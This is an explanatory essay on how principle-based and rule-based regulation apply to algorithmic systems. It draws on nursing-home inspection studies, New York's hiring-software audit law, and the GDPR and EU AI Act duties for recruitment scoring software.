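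Broad duties survived when the UK government replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) with two regulators in 2013. One of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced a Consumer Duty in July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether customers get them. In September 2025 the FCA said it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing requirements, including this duty. A lender that uses software to assess borrowers must therefore be able to show that it treats customers well, but no FCA rule prescribes a test for the software.

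In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers to harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its existing rules apply to AI. Black's account predicts such requests, since people who bear the risk of misreading a principle want somebody to spell it out. But too much guidance would recreate the confusion Black saw in 2008, when compliance staff searched every FSA speech for hints.

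### Nursing homes in two countries

Nursing-home inspection offers a closer comparison of principles and rules than the FSA's record, because Britain did not run a system of detailed rules alongside its principles. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, negotiated by governments, owners, unions and consumer groups. Staff were to respect residents' dignity, for example, and homes were to provide a homelike environment. In the United States, inspectors were checking homes against more than 500 federal regulations by 1986, and state regulations brought the total above 1,000 in most states.

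In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared the Australian and American systems. They expected inspectors to apply the Australian standards inconsistently and were at first embarrassed to describe them to American officials. They changed their minds after seeing the results. John Braithwaite's later theory of legal certainty also draws on the idea that a few broad requirements can be more predictable than many narrow ones.

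To test consistency, an experienced nurse visited each of 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official inspection team. The nurse and the team each rated the home on all 31 standards, without discussing them during the visit, as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". For the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The homes' total scores, calculated by adding up the ratings, had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

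The American studies also sent two teams to the same homes, but they counted agreement differently.

| Place | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of all the violations found |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Together | Both teams cited 58% of all the violations found |

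These percentages are not comparable with the Australian ones, which count agreement that a home met a standard, making high percentages easier to reach. Suppose two teams check a home against 500 regulations and each cites 20 violations, of which only five are the same. The teams agree about 470 of the 500 regulations, or 94%, but they agree on only five of the 35 violations that at least one team cited, or 14%.

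Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply to part of this objection. On 12 of the 31 standards, inspectors gave fewer than half the homes a "met" rating, so they were not simply approving everything. They also agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones.

Better evidence comes from within the United States. Researchers in Wisconsin asked pairs of nursing-home professionals to rate homes on just 11 criteria. The pairs judged the quality of care fairly consistently, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. But their ratings had almost no relationship to the number of violations that state inspectors, working under hundreds of regulations, had cited in the same homes.

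Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed 44 American nursing home inspections and 59 Australian ones. No American team could check 1,000 regulations in one visit. Some regulations had dropped out of use, and what a team noticed depended on whether it included a nurse, a pharmacist or a dietician. One team found such serious problems with food that it could not investigate them all before its deadline. It marked every dietary regulation as met and booked a specialist, who came two weeks later and found that the home was violating many of them.

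Inspectors usually decided first that something was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. Depending on how hard they looked, they might cite one violation, three or none for the same problem. Legislators had added rules to reduce inspectors' discretion, but the extra rules therefore increased it. Australian teams could discuss every standard, list the good and bad points under each, and explain their ratings to the home's managers. If they had no evidence on a standard, they had to go back and collect some.

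Prescribed inspection methods caused further problems. If inspectors counted the residents who attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Until 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents. Some secretly added residents who were obviously neglected, while others kept to the sample and ignored neglected residents outside it. Australian inspectors followed up whatever worried them. They also asked residents for their opinions, so two teams needed to agree only on whether residents liked the food, not on what good food was.

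The Australian approach also had drawbacks. Ninety-three percent of the directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards, so the short text depended on a great deal of shared training. The study covered two states but did not test whether inspectors in one would agree with inspectors in the other, and the researchers doubted they would.

Inspections can also be consistent without being accurate. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. The initial Australian visits consistently missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian system reliably found problems that a fairly shallow inspection could reveal.

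### New York's rule on hiring software

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, a narrow rule for software that employers use to score or rank people for hiring or promotion. It took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer must pay an independent auditor to test the software every year and publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software and how to request an alternative process, although it need not provide one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

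For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the ratio that American agencies use in the four-fifths test. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer whose software has low ratios does not have to fix it or stop using it. The city relied on publicity to change employers' behaviour.

For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, argues that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92, which is close to equal. If 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the company interviews only those 20, it interviews 18 men and two women, but the audit does not detect the disparity.

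The city's rules are less specific on other matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The definition of the software mattered most. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same product. One gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between experience and an interview. The other gives the score 30%, and experience and the interview 35% each. The first company needs an audit and the second does not, even if the software marks down the same women at both.

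An outsider cannot see these weights. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The other employers may have been breaking the law, but they may also have used no such software, decided that their software fell outside the definition, or sent their notices by email. Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing which employers the law covers, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

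The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only about four months after the law took effect. But audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the Cornell researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also described employers that had stopped using the software even though the city was not enforcing the law. Dropping the software helped applicants only if the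 recruiters who replaced it were fairer, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

The published results were suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios in the reports the Cornell researchers analysed, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many products on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer could have a financial reason not to publish, since one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 might help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination claim.

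Enforcement did little to change these incentives. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software was involved have no reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

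### Who held the discretion

The two reviews in New York resemble the double inspections of American nursing homes. Both reviewers applied the same short, fairly precise law, but one found far more problems than the other. The Comptroller's auditors were looking for failures and reported only potential violations, so the true number may be lower than 17. But the city's staff checked carelessly, without using their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, and the law's precise wording did not make up for that.

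Both rules and principles left room for discretion in these cases. British bank managers decided what prudence required, American inspectors decided which of 1,000 regulations to cite, and New York employers decided whether the law applied to them. Australian inspectors also had wide discretion, but they had to explain their ratings to each home's managers, and if a home appealed, a review panel saw their notes on every standard. New York employers do not have to explain why they consider themselves exempt. Legislators could correct this and still use precise rules, for example by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to register it and state how much weight the score has.

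The Australian method is less clearly suited to algorithmic systems. A resident can tell an inspector that the food is bad, but a rejected applicant usually knows only the decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Biased scoring is therefore more like the medication errors that inspectors missed on the Australian visits. Finding it takes records, calculations and access to the software, so there is a case for prescribing measurements even where the underlying duty is broad.

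New York's experience doesn't show whether such measurements reduce discrimination, because too few employers published results and the law required no improvement from those that did. The nursing-home researchers mostly measured whether inspectors agreed with each other, not whether care improved. Nobody in these cases tested a broad fairness duty, backed by expert inspectors, on the hiring software that Local Law 144 covers. Even a good result for recruitment might not transfer to medical software, because doctors can often check a prediction against what later happens to the patient, while employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

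## How does a risk-based law tell one organisation what to do?

The GDPR already gives employers in the EU the broad fairness duty that New York's law lacks, because it covers every application they process by computer. From December 2027 the AI Act will add duties for the scoring software. Suppose the hiring company is based in the EU and wants to start using such software next spring. Under the GDPR the company is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data only on the company's instructions. If the vendor also used applicants' CVs to improve its product, it would become a controller for that purpose.

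### Principles and proof

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles the company must follow. The company needs a legal basis for using applicants' data and must treat applicants fairly and openly. It may use a CV to fill a vacancy but not to sell the applicant insurance. It may collect only the data it needs, which probably excludes photographs and marital status. It must keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

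The company must also be able to demonstrate that it does all this, which affects who has the burden of proof in court. In 2019 hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of the people affected sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But although an organisation may choose its own safeguards, the court held that it has to prove they were appropriate, and that judges have to examine the measures themselves.

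Three articles govern the company's choice. Article 24 covers compliance in general, Article 25 covers the design of the processing, and Article 32 covers security. All three require the company to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are. Articles 25 and 32 also allow it to consider cost and the state of the art, while Article 24 does not mention cost.

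A bakery that hires twice a year can probably keep CVs in a password-protected mailbox. A company with thousands of applications should encrypt them, control who can open them and test these protections regularly. Article 25 applies before the company buys any software, so the company should ask whether the software can score applications without using names, photographs or dates of birth.

Only the safeguards vary with risk. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2014 statement that people keep the same rights however low the risk is. The bakery must still send applicants a copy of their data if they ask, normally within a month.

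### When the company must write an impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing and gives examples. One is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, if decisions that seriously affect them are based on it. The decisions need only be based on the evaluation, so the company can't avoid the duty by having a recruiter make the final choice.

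National authorities also publish lists of processing that requires an assessment, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing these with a single EU list. The list from the French authority, the CNIL, includes profiling for human resources and gives recruitment algorithms as an example. For cases that no list covers, guidelines from 2017 set out nine warning signs, including scoring people, processing data on a large scale and using new technology. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and the hiring company has at least those three.

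The assessment must contain at least four things:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures that will address those risks.

The company must consult its data protection officer if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of applicants or their representatives. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the vendor replaces the scoring model. The GDPR doesn't require it to publish the assessment.

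The third item covers risks to people, including discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation as well as loss of privacy. The company may also want to assess its own risk of a fine or bad publicity, but that belongs in a different document. The two kinds of risk can differ widely. If a list of applicants leaks, the company may be embarrassed for a day, while an applicant whose current employer sees the list may lose a job.

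In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million, partly because it had not assessed the impact of the software it used to score couriers and decide who could book shifts first. Foodinho also had no proper procedure for couriers to challenge the results.

### A sample assessment

The details in this example are invented. The company receives 6,000 applications a year for 150 vacancies, and 20 popular vacancies attract 4,500 of them. It plans to score applications only for those 20 vacancies. Recruiters will read the 40 highest-scoring applications for each, or 800 in total, and invite about ten people for each.

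The first two parts of the assessment might read as follows:

- Purpose: to find suitable applicants for popular vacancies. The software compares each CV with the job description and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The company relies on its legitimate interest in choosing suitable staff.
- Necessity: reading all 4,500 applications at five minutes each would take 375 hours a year. Reading 800 takes about 67 hours. Recruiters will continue to read every application for the other 130 vacancies, where scoring would save little time.

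The GDPR does not prescribe a scale for grading risks, so the company uses its own.

| Risk to applicants | Likelihood and severity | Measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software ranks women or older people too low | Likely, serious | Test it on past applications, compare shortlisting rates every quarter, and stop using it if an unexplained gap appears | Medium |
| The software ranks people with disabilities too low, for example because of career breaks | Possible, serious | Require the vendor to ignore career breaks | Medium, because the company cannot check the result |
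| The software misreads an unusual CV or a foreign qualification | Likely, moderate | Let applicants correct the extracted details before they submit | Low |
| Outsiders find out who has applied | Unlikely, serious | Encrypt the data, limit access to the recruiters for that vacancy, and delete the data after six months | Low |
| Nobody reads a good application because the software gave it a low score | Almost certain, serious | Let any applicant ask for a recruiter to read the application | High |

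Data on health and ethnic origin are special categories under the GDPR, and employers generally may not process them without a specific exception. An employer may therefore be unable to measure whether its software disadvantages people because of their health or ethnic origin. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 extended an existing exception for companies that build AI systems to companies that use them. The exception does not oblige companies to look for bias, but it lets them process such data to detect and correct it if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

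The last row is a bigger problem because its measure hardly reduces the risk. The 3,700 applicants below the top 40 can ask for a recruiter to read their applications, but few will, because they don't know that the software scored them low. An accurate assessment has to record the risk as high.

Article 36 then requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. The authorities interpret this as applying only when a high risk remains after the planned measures, although the literal wording could cover any processing that would be high-risk without safeguards, which would include nearly everything that needs an assessment. The authority has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases, and can ban the processing.

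Few companies would want to wait, and this one has a simpler option. Recruiters can read all 4,500 applications and record their own view before they see the score. The software then only points out good applications that a tired recruiter missed. The company saves almost none of the 308 hours it hoped to, and may decide the software isn't worth buying, which would be a proper outcome of the assessment.

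### Decisions that software makes alone

If the company recorded the last risk as medium so that it could go ahead with its original plan, it would still face a much more specific provision, Article 22 of the GDPR. This gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

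Article 22 is close to a rule. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

None of the exceptions fits the company well. No general law authorises employers to reject applicants automatically, and applicants who fear losing their chance of a job can hardly refuse consent. On the contract exception, guidelines from the data protection authorities accept that automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. But this company's recruiters could read all 4,500 applications in about ten working weeks of one person's time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article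 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would weaken this objection.

The company might reply that recruiters, not its software, choose whom to invite. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made a similar argument in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which then declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

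In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank would not have the information and the agency that had it would not have to provide it. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

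This leaves the company's original plan in serious difficulty. The score is the only reason for rejecting 3,700 applicants, so those decisions are clearly automated even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment matters more for employers whose recruiters look at every application but nearly always follow the ranking. Their position depends on what "draws strongly" means in recruitment, which the Court did not have to decide. Employers are probably safe if their recruiters overrule the score in a quarter of cases, but probably not if they do so once a year.

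A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with what a rejected person may find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result may be acceptable. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

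An employer that rejects people automatically should therefore be able to tell an applicant something like "two more years of experience would have put you on the shortlist". The GDPR's wording, "meaningful information about the logic involved", was much vaguer. Courts made it more specific, just as they turned "habitable" into a requirement for heating in Korobkin's example. This took nearly seven years after the GDPR began to apply, and in the meantime companies had to guess what it required.

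### How the AI Act classifies the software

The AI Act starts by asking what kind of system the vendor is selling. Hiring software can fall into any of its four tiers.

| Tier | Example from hiring | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Software that infers applicants' emotions from a video interview | Nobody may sell or use it for this purpose, except for medical or safety reasons |
| High-risk | Software that scores and ranks applicants | The vendor and the employer have detailed duties |
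| Transparency | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | The vendor must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter for the recruiters' inbox | The Act adds no specific duties |

Before choosing a tier, the vendor has to determine whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is, two questions set out in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A formula that people wrote entirely by hand, such as two points for each year of experience, is probably not an AI system, but the GDPR still applies to it and it can discriminate just as much.

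The vendor specifies a system's intended purpose. The system is normally high-risk if that purpose matches an entry in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The entry for recruitment covers placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through a formal procedure.

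The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat scoring software as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the company is no longer making solely automated decisions if recruiters properly read every application.

### When a listed system is not high-risk

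The vendor has one way out. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The vendor can claim this only if the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
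- prepare for an assessment.

The vendor makes this judgement itself, but it does not estimate how much harm the system might do. According to the draft guidelines, the four conditions are the whole test. A system that meets one of them may qualify even though some risk remains, and a vendor cannot justify exempting a system that meets none of them by arguing that it is harmless in practice. The European Commission adds that vendors must read the conditions narrowly.

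The draft applies them to software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already decided on the tasks and qualifications and the software only turns them into text, the software performs a procedural task and is exempt. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it affects who can get the job. The European Commission's employment guidance also exempts software that checks an official register to see whether an applicant is a qualified lawyer, and software that arranges interview times.

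The scoring software does not qualify for the exemption. Giving people a score is not a narrow procedural task, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, and the scoring software does this. Splitting the product into several harmless-looking modules would not help the vendor, because the draft guidelines treat modules that together influence a decision as a single system.

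A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the product and register the product in an EU database. Under the July 2026 amendments, which shortened the registration form, the vendor must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons. An employer can therefore see that a vendor has claimed the exemption but has to ask for the reasons. National authorities can demand the full document, reclassify the system and fine a vendor that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

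The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, after missing the Act's 2 February deadline. The examples are useful to a vendor now, but the Commission may change them in the final version.

### When the duties begin

The postponed high-risk duties apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

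Many products will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Act, the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the December date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the vendor may also keep selling new copies of the same model. A vendor that launches its software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to the hiring company in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

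How much the transitional exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. A vendor that retrains its scoring model every few months may lose the exemption quickly, while one that leaves an old model untouched can keep it. This gives vendors a reason not to improve their products, although the GDPR still applies to the employers who use them.

### The vendor's risk management cycle

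Article 9 sets out the steps of the risk management system that the provider must run. For the scoring software, the cycle might look like this:

1. The vendor identifies known and foreseeable risks, for example that the software will learn from past hiring to prefer men.
2. It estimates these risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse. It knows, for example, that busy recruiters may reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications.
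3. It adds risks that appear once customers use the product. Employers might report that the software gives low scores to people with foreign degrees.
4. It adopts measures against these risks, tests them and starts again.

Article 9 also puts the measures in order. The vendor must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible, for example by training the model on a measure of success other than past managers' choices. It must then control the risks it cannot remove, for example by showing recruiters a random sample of low-scoring applications. Finally, it must give employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The vendor therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could have changed the design instead.

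The vendor has to test the software before selling it, against measures and thresholds that the vendor defined beforehand. This stops the vendor from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but the Act does not set the threshold. One vendor might require women's shortlisting rate to be at least 80% of men's, and another 95%. The vendor also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For recruitment software, the vendor then checks its own compliance with the Act, with no outside body involved.

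Article 9 covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or information. The employer is responsible for how it uses the product. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It must also use the vendor's information in its GDPR impact assessment, so the vendor's test results should eventually replace some of the guesses in the sample above.

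The AI Act has its own fundamental rights impact assessment, which applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to score job applicants therefore needs one, while a private manufacturer doing the same does not. The 2026 amendments allow the hospital to reuse the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment.

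### Who grades the risk

The main difference between the two laws is who decides how risky the processing is. Under the GDPR, the company mostly decides this itself, subject to the regulators' lists and later review by an authority or a court. Under the AI Act, the legislature has already classed recruitment software as high-risk, and vendors exercise their own judgement only within that category.

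If the bakery buys the same scoring software for its two vacancies a year, it may reasonably conclude that its evaluation of applicants is not extensive and so doesn't need a GDPR impact assessment. The software remains high-risk under the AI Act, and the vendor's duties are the same as if it had sold only to large employers.

Categories can also miss risky uses. Software that ranks people who want to rent a flat from a private landlord is not on the AI Act's list unless it also scores their creditworthiness. Yet it could keep someone out of a home as easily as hiring software, which is on the list, could keep them out of a job. A large landlord would probably still need a GDPR impact assessment, because Article 35 depends on the likely effect on people, whether or not the law mentions housing.

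## Why do organisations prefer risk-oriented approaches?

Companies tend to ask for laws that scale duties to risk, and many would like to do the scaling themselves. They do so even though grading risks is more work for an employer than looking up a number in a rule, and the result is less certain. Most of the evidence for this preference comes from their responses to government consultations on new laws.

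### What companies told the European Commission

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper, a policy document that comes before a proposed law, on how to regulate AI. It suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses only. A use would normally count as high-risk if both the sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the application could cause significant harm. Over the next four months 1,215 people and organisations answered an online questionnaire, and the Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) breaks down their answers.

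| Respondents | Would limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses | See a need for new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 63% | 11% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 53% | 41% |
| All industry and business | 54.6% | 19% |
| Citizens | 39% | 56% |
| All respondents | 42.5% | 42% |

A small majority of business respondents favoured the limit, but it is hard to tell why. A company that believes safeguards should match the harm would favour it, and so would one that wants the law to cover as little as possible.

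In their written comments, businesses favoured guidelines and self-assessment, asked for a clearer definition of high risk, and objected to the Commission's plan to treat certain uses, including recruitment, as high-risk whatever the sector. Universities and civil society groups didn't reject risk-based regulation either, but many thought two levels of risk were too crude, and some groups wanted independent bodies to check the systems. Each side later got part of what it wanted. The AI Act has four tiers and classes recruitment software as high-risk, but it lets vendors of that software check their own compliance.

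Political scientists later compared 505 of the replies, all from organisations in the EU. About 40% came from companies and business associations. Respondents had used a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important) to rate six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

| Type of organisation | Average concern about AI | Average importance of legal requirements |
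|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted a less demanding law, but a score of 4.18 out of 5 does not suggest that they rejected binding requirements. The gap between business and the rest was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Companies with more to lose may resist regulation harder, people who work with the technology may find it less alarming, or both, and the scores can't be used to tell which. Respondents chose to take part, so the averages describe organisations that cared enough to reply.

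### Later evidence from Britain and the EU

In 2022 the DRCF invited comments on two papers, one about the harms and benefits of algorithms and one about auditing them. It received 31 replies. Many respondents wanted regulators to judge the risk of an algorithm by its use, and several wanted riskier algorithms to be audited more intensively. One contrasted a single decision that has little effect on anyone with a system that affects educational outcomes across the country.

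This is weak evidence about companies, because only 26% of the replies, or about eight, came from private firms. Meta and Microsoft took part, but so did the Trades Union Congress and the consumer organisation Which?, and the DRCF mostly doesn't report who said what. The replies do suggest that judging an algorithm by its use also appeals to people outside business.

In June 2023, after the European Parliament voted for a stricter version of the AI Act, executives of about 150 companies signed an open letter of protest. They wanted the law to keep to broad principles and a risk-based approach for generative AI.

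The Commission asked for comments again in autumn 2025, this time on simplifying its digital laws. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports 512 replies, 63% of them from companies and business associations. Businesses of all sizes wanted to strengthen the GDPR's risk-based approach, while most of the non-governmental organisations warned against weakening protection.

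DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that speaks for more than 56,000 businesses, criticised in its *AI omnibus* (February 2026) a list of safeguards that companies must apply whenever they use sensitive data to look for bias. It called the list an "exhaustive checklist" and preferred the GDPR's model, in which each organisation chooses its safeguards and is accountable for the choice.

The EU's July 2026 amendments kept the AI Act's risk tiers but delayed the high-risk duties. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider reforms too slow and digital-rights groups thought they went too far. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, judged the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

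### Cost in proportion to harm

Companies have a good argument about cost. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and that compliance would cost each company at most about €10,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In September 2025 a business association told Commission officials that the true figure was about €100,000 for each high-risk project.

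Suppose a company uses 40 AI systems and four of them are high-risk. At the business association's estimate of €100,000 per system, the company pays €400,000 if the duties cover only those four and €4 million if they cover all 40. The association had an interest in quoting a high figure, but even at €17,500 per system, covering all 40 would cost ten times as much (€700,000 instead of €70,000), so the argument doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

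Companies' objections to the AI literacy duty fit this reasoning. Since February 2025, the AI Act has required every organisation that provides or uses AI to give its staff a "sufficient level" of knowledge about it, however harmless the system. Businesses objected to this duty more consistently than to most others. One company told the Commission that it had spent between €100,000 and €150,000 on training.

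However, companies that care about proportion should also accept heavy duties where the harm could be serious. In their 2020 position papers, businesses broadly agreed with mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, but some disputed which uses belonged in that category. Recruitment was one of the disputed uses, though an applicant who loses a job because of a bad score might reasonably consider it high-risk.

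### Judging a system by its use

A rule about a technology treats all its uses alike, even when some are more harmful than others. One respondent to the DRCF gave the example of synthetic media, which people can use for political disinformation or for special effects in films.

This is a strong reason to regulate by use, but it doesn't show who should judge those uses. The AI Act's tiers also depend on use, but the legislature set them. Companies that want to assess context themselves need a further argument, for example that officials can't foresee every use or that a company knows its own workplace better than officials do.

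Organisations are often right that they know the risks of their own systems better than legislators do. A company that uses an algorithm to rank job applicants, for example, knows that its recruiters are overworked in January and tend to trust the ranking then, which no legislator could know. But the company also knows what each safeguard would cost, and rejected applicants take part in the risk assessment only if the company invites them.

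### A method that departments and countries can share

Large companies already employ people to assess risks. Banks have credit risk committees, manufacturers have safety engineers, and most big firms have an information security team. A law that requires a risk assessment gives these people a familiar task, whereas a new prohibition may require the company to change its product.

Two documents now adapt this way of working to AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions, which the hiring company might carry out like this:

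- Govern: make the head of recruitment responsible for the scoring software, and decide how much risk the company will accept.
- Map: write down what the software is for, who could suffer if it goes wrong, and how recruiters really use it.
- Measure: compare shortlisting rates for men and women every quarter, and check a sample of rejected applications by hand.
- Manage: fix the problems in order of seriousness, or stop using the software.

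ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation picks safeguards from a list and has to justify leaving any out. An independent auditor can then certify the organisation. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security, so a company already certified under ISO/IEC 27001 can use much of the same paperwork and many of the same meetings for both.

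Neither document sets a limit on bias. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, and an ISO auditor checks whether the company followed a sound process. A bank and a hospital can therefore use the same framework.

The lack of fixed limits also helps a company that works in several countries. If it recruits in New York, Berlin and London, it faces a prescribed audit in New York and impact assessments in Berlin and London. One internal process can supply much of the evidence for all three. The company must still comply with each law, however, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

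It would be cheaper still if the three cities agreed on one precise rule. The attraction of a common method therefore depends on governments continuing to disagree, which seems likely. Even within the EU, 57% of respondents to a 2025 Commission survey expected divided supervision under the AI Act to cause them difficulty. The survey received only 44 replies, all from signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early.

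### Room to change

Several of the DRCF's respondents wanted regulators to be able to adapt as algorithmic systems become more powerful and are put to new uses. A duty to manage risk allows for this. If researchers publish a better test for bias, a vendor can adopt it without waiting for the law to change.

When companies ask for flexibility for themselves, they mean something narrower, in that they would like to be free to change their products while the law stays the same. DIGITALEUROPE wanted firm protection from new requirements for systems already on the market. It also wanted authorities to ignore limited updates when deciding whether a product had changed enough to lose that protection. It said industry needs at least 12 months to implement technical standards after their formal adoption.

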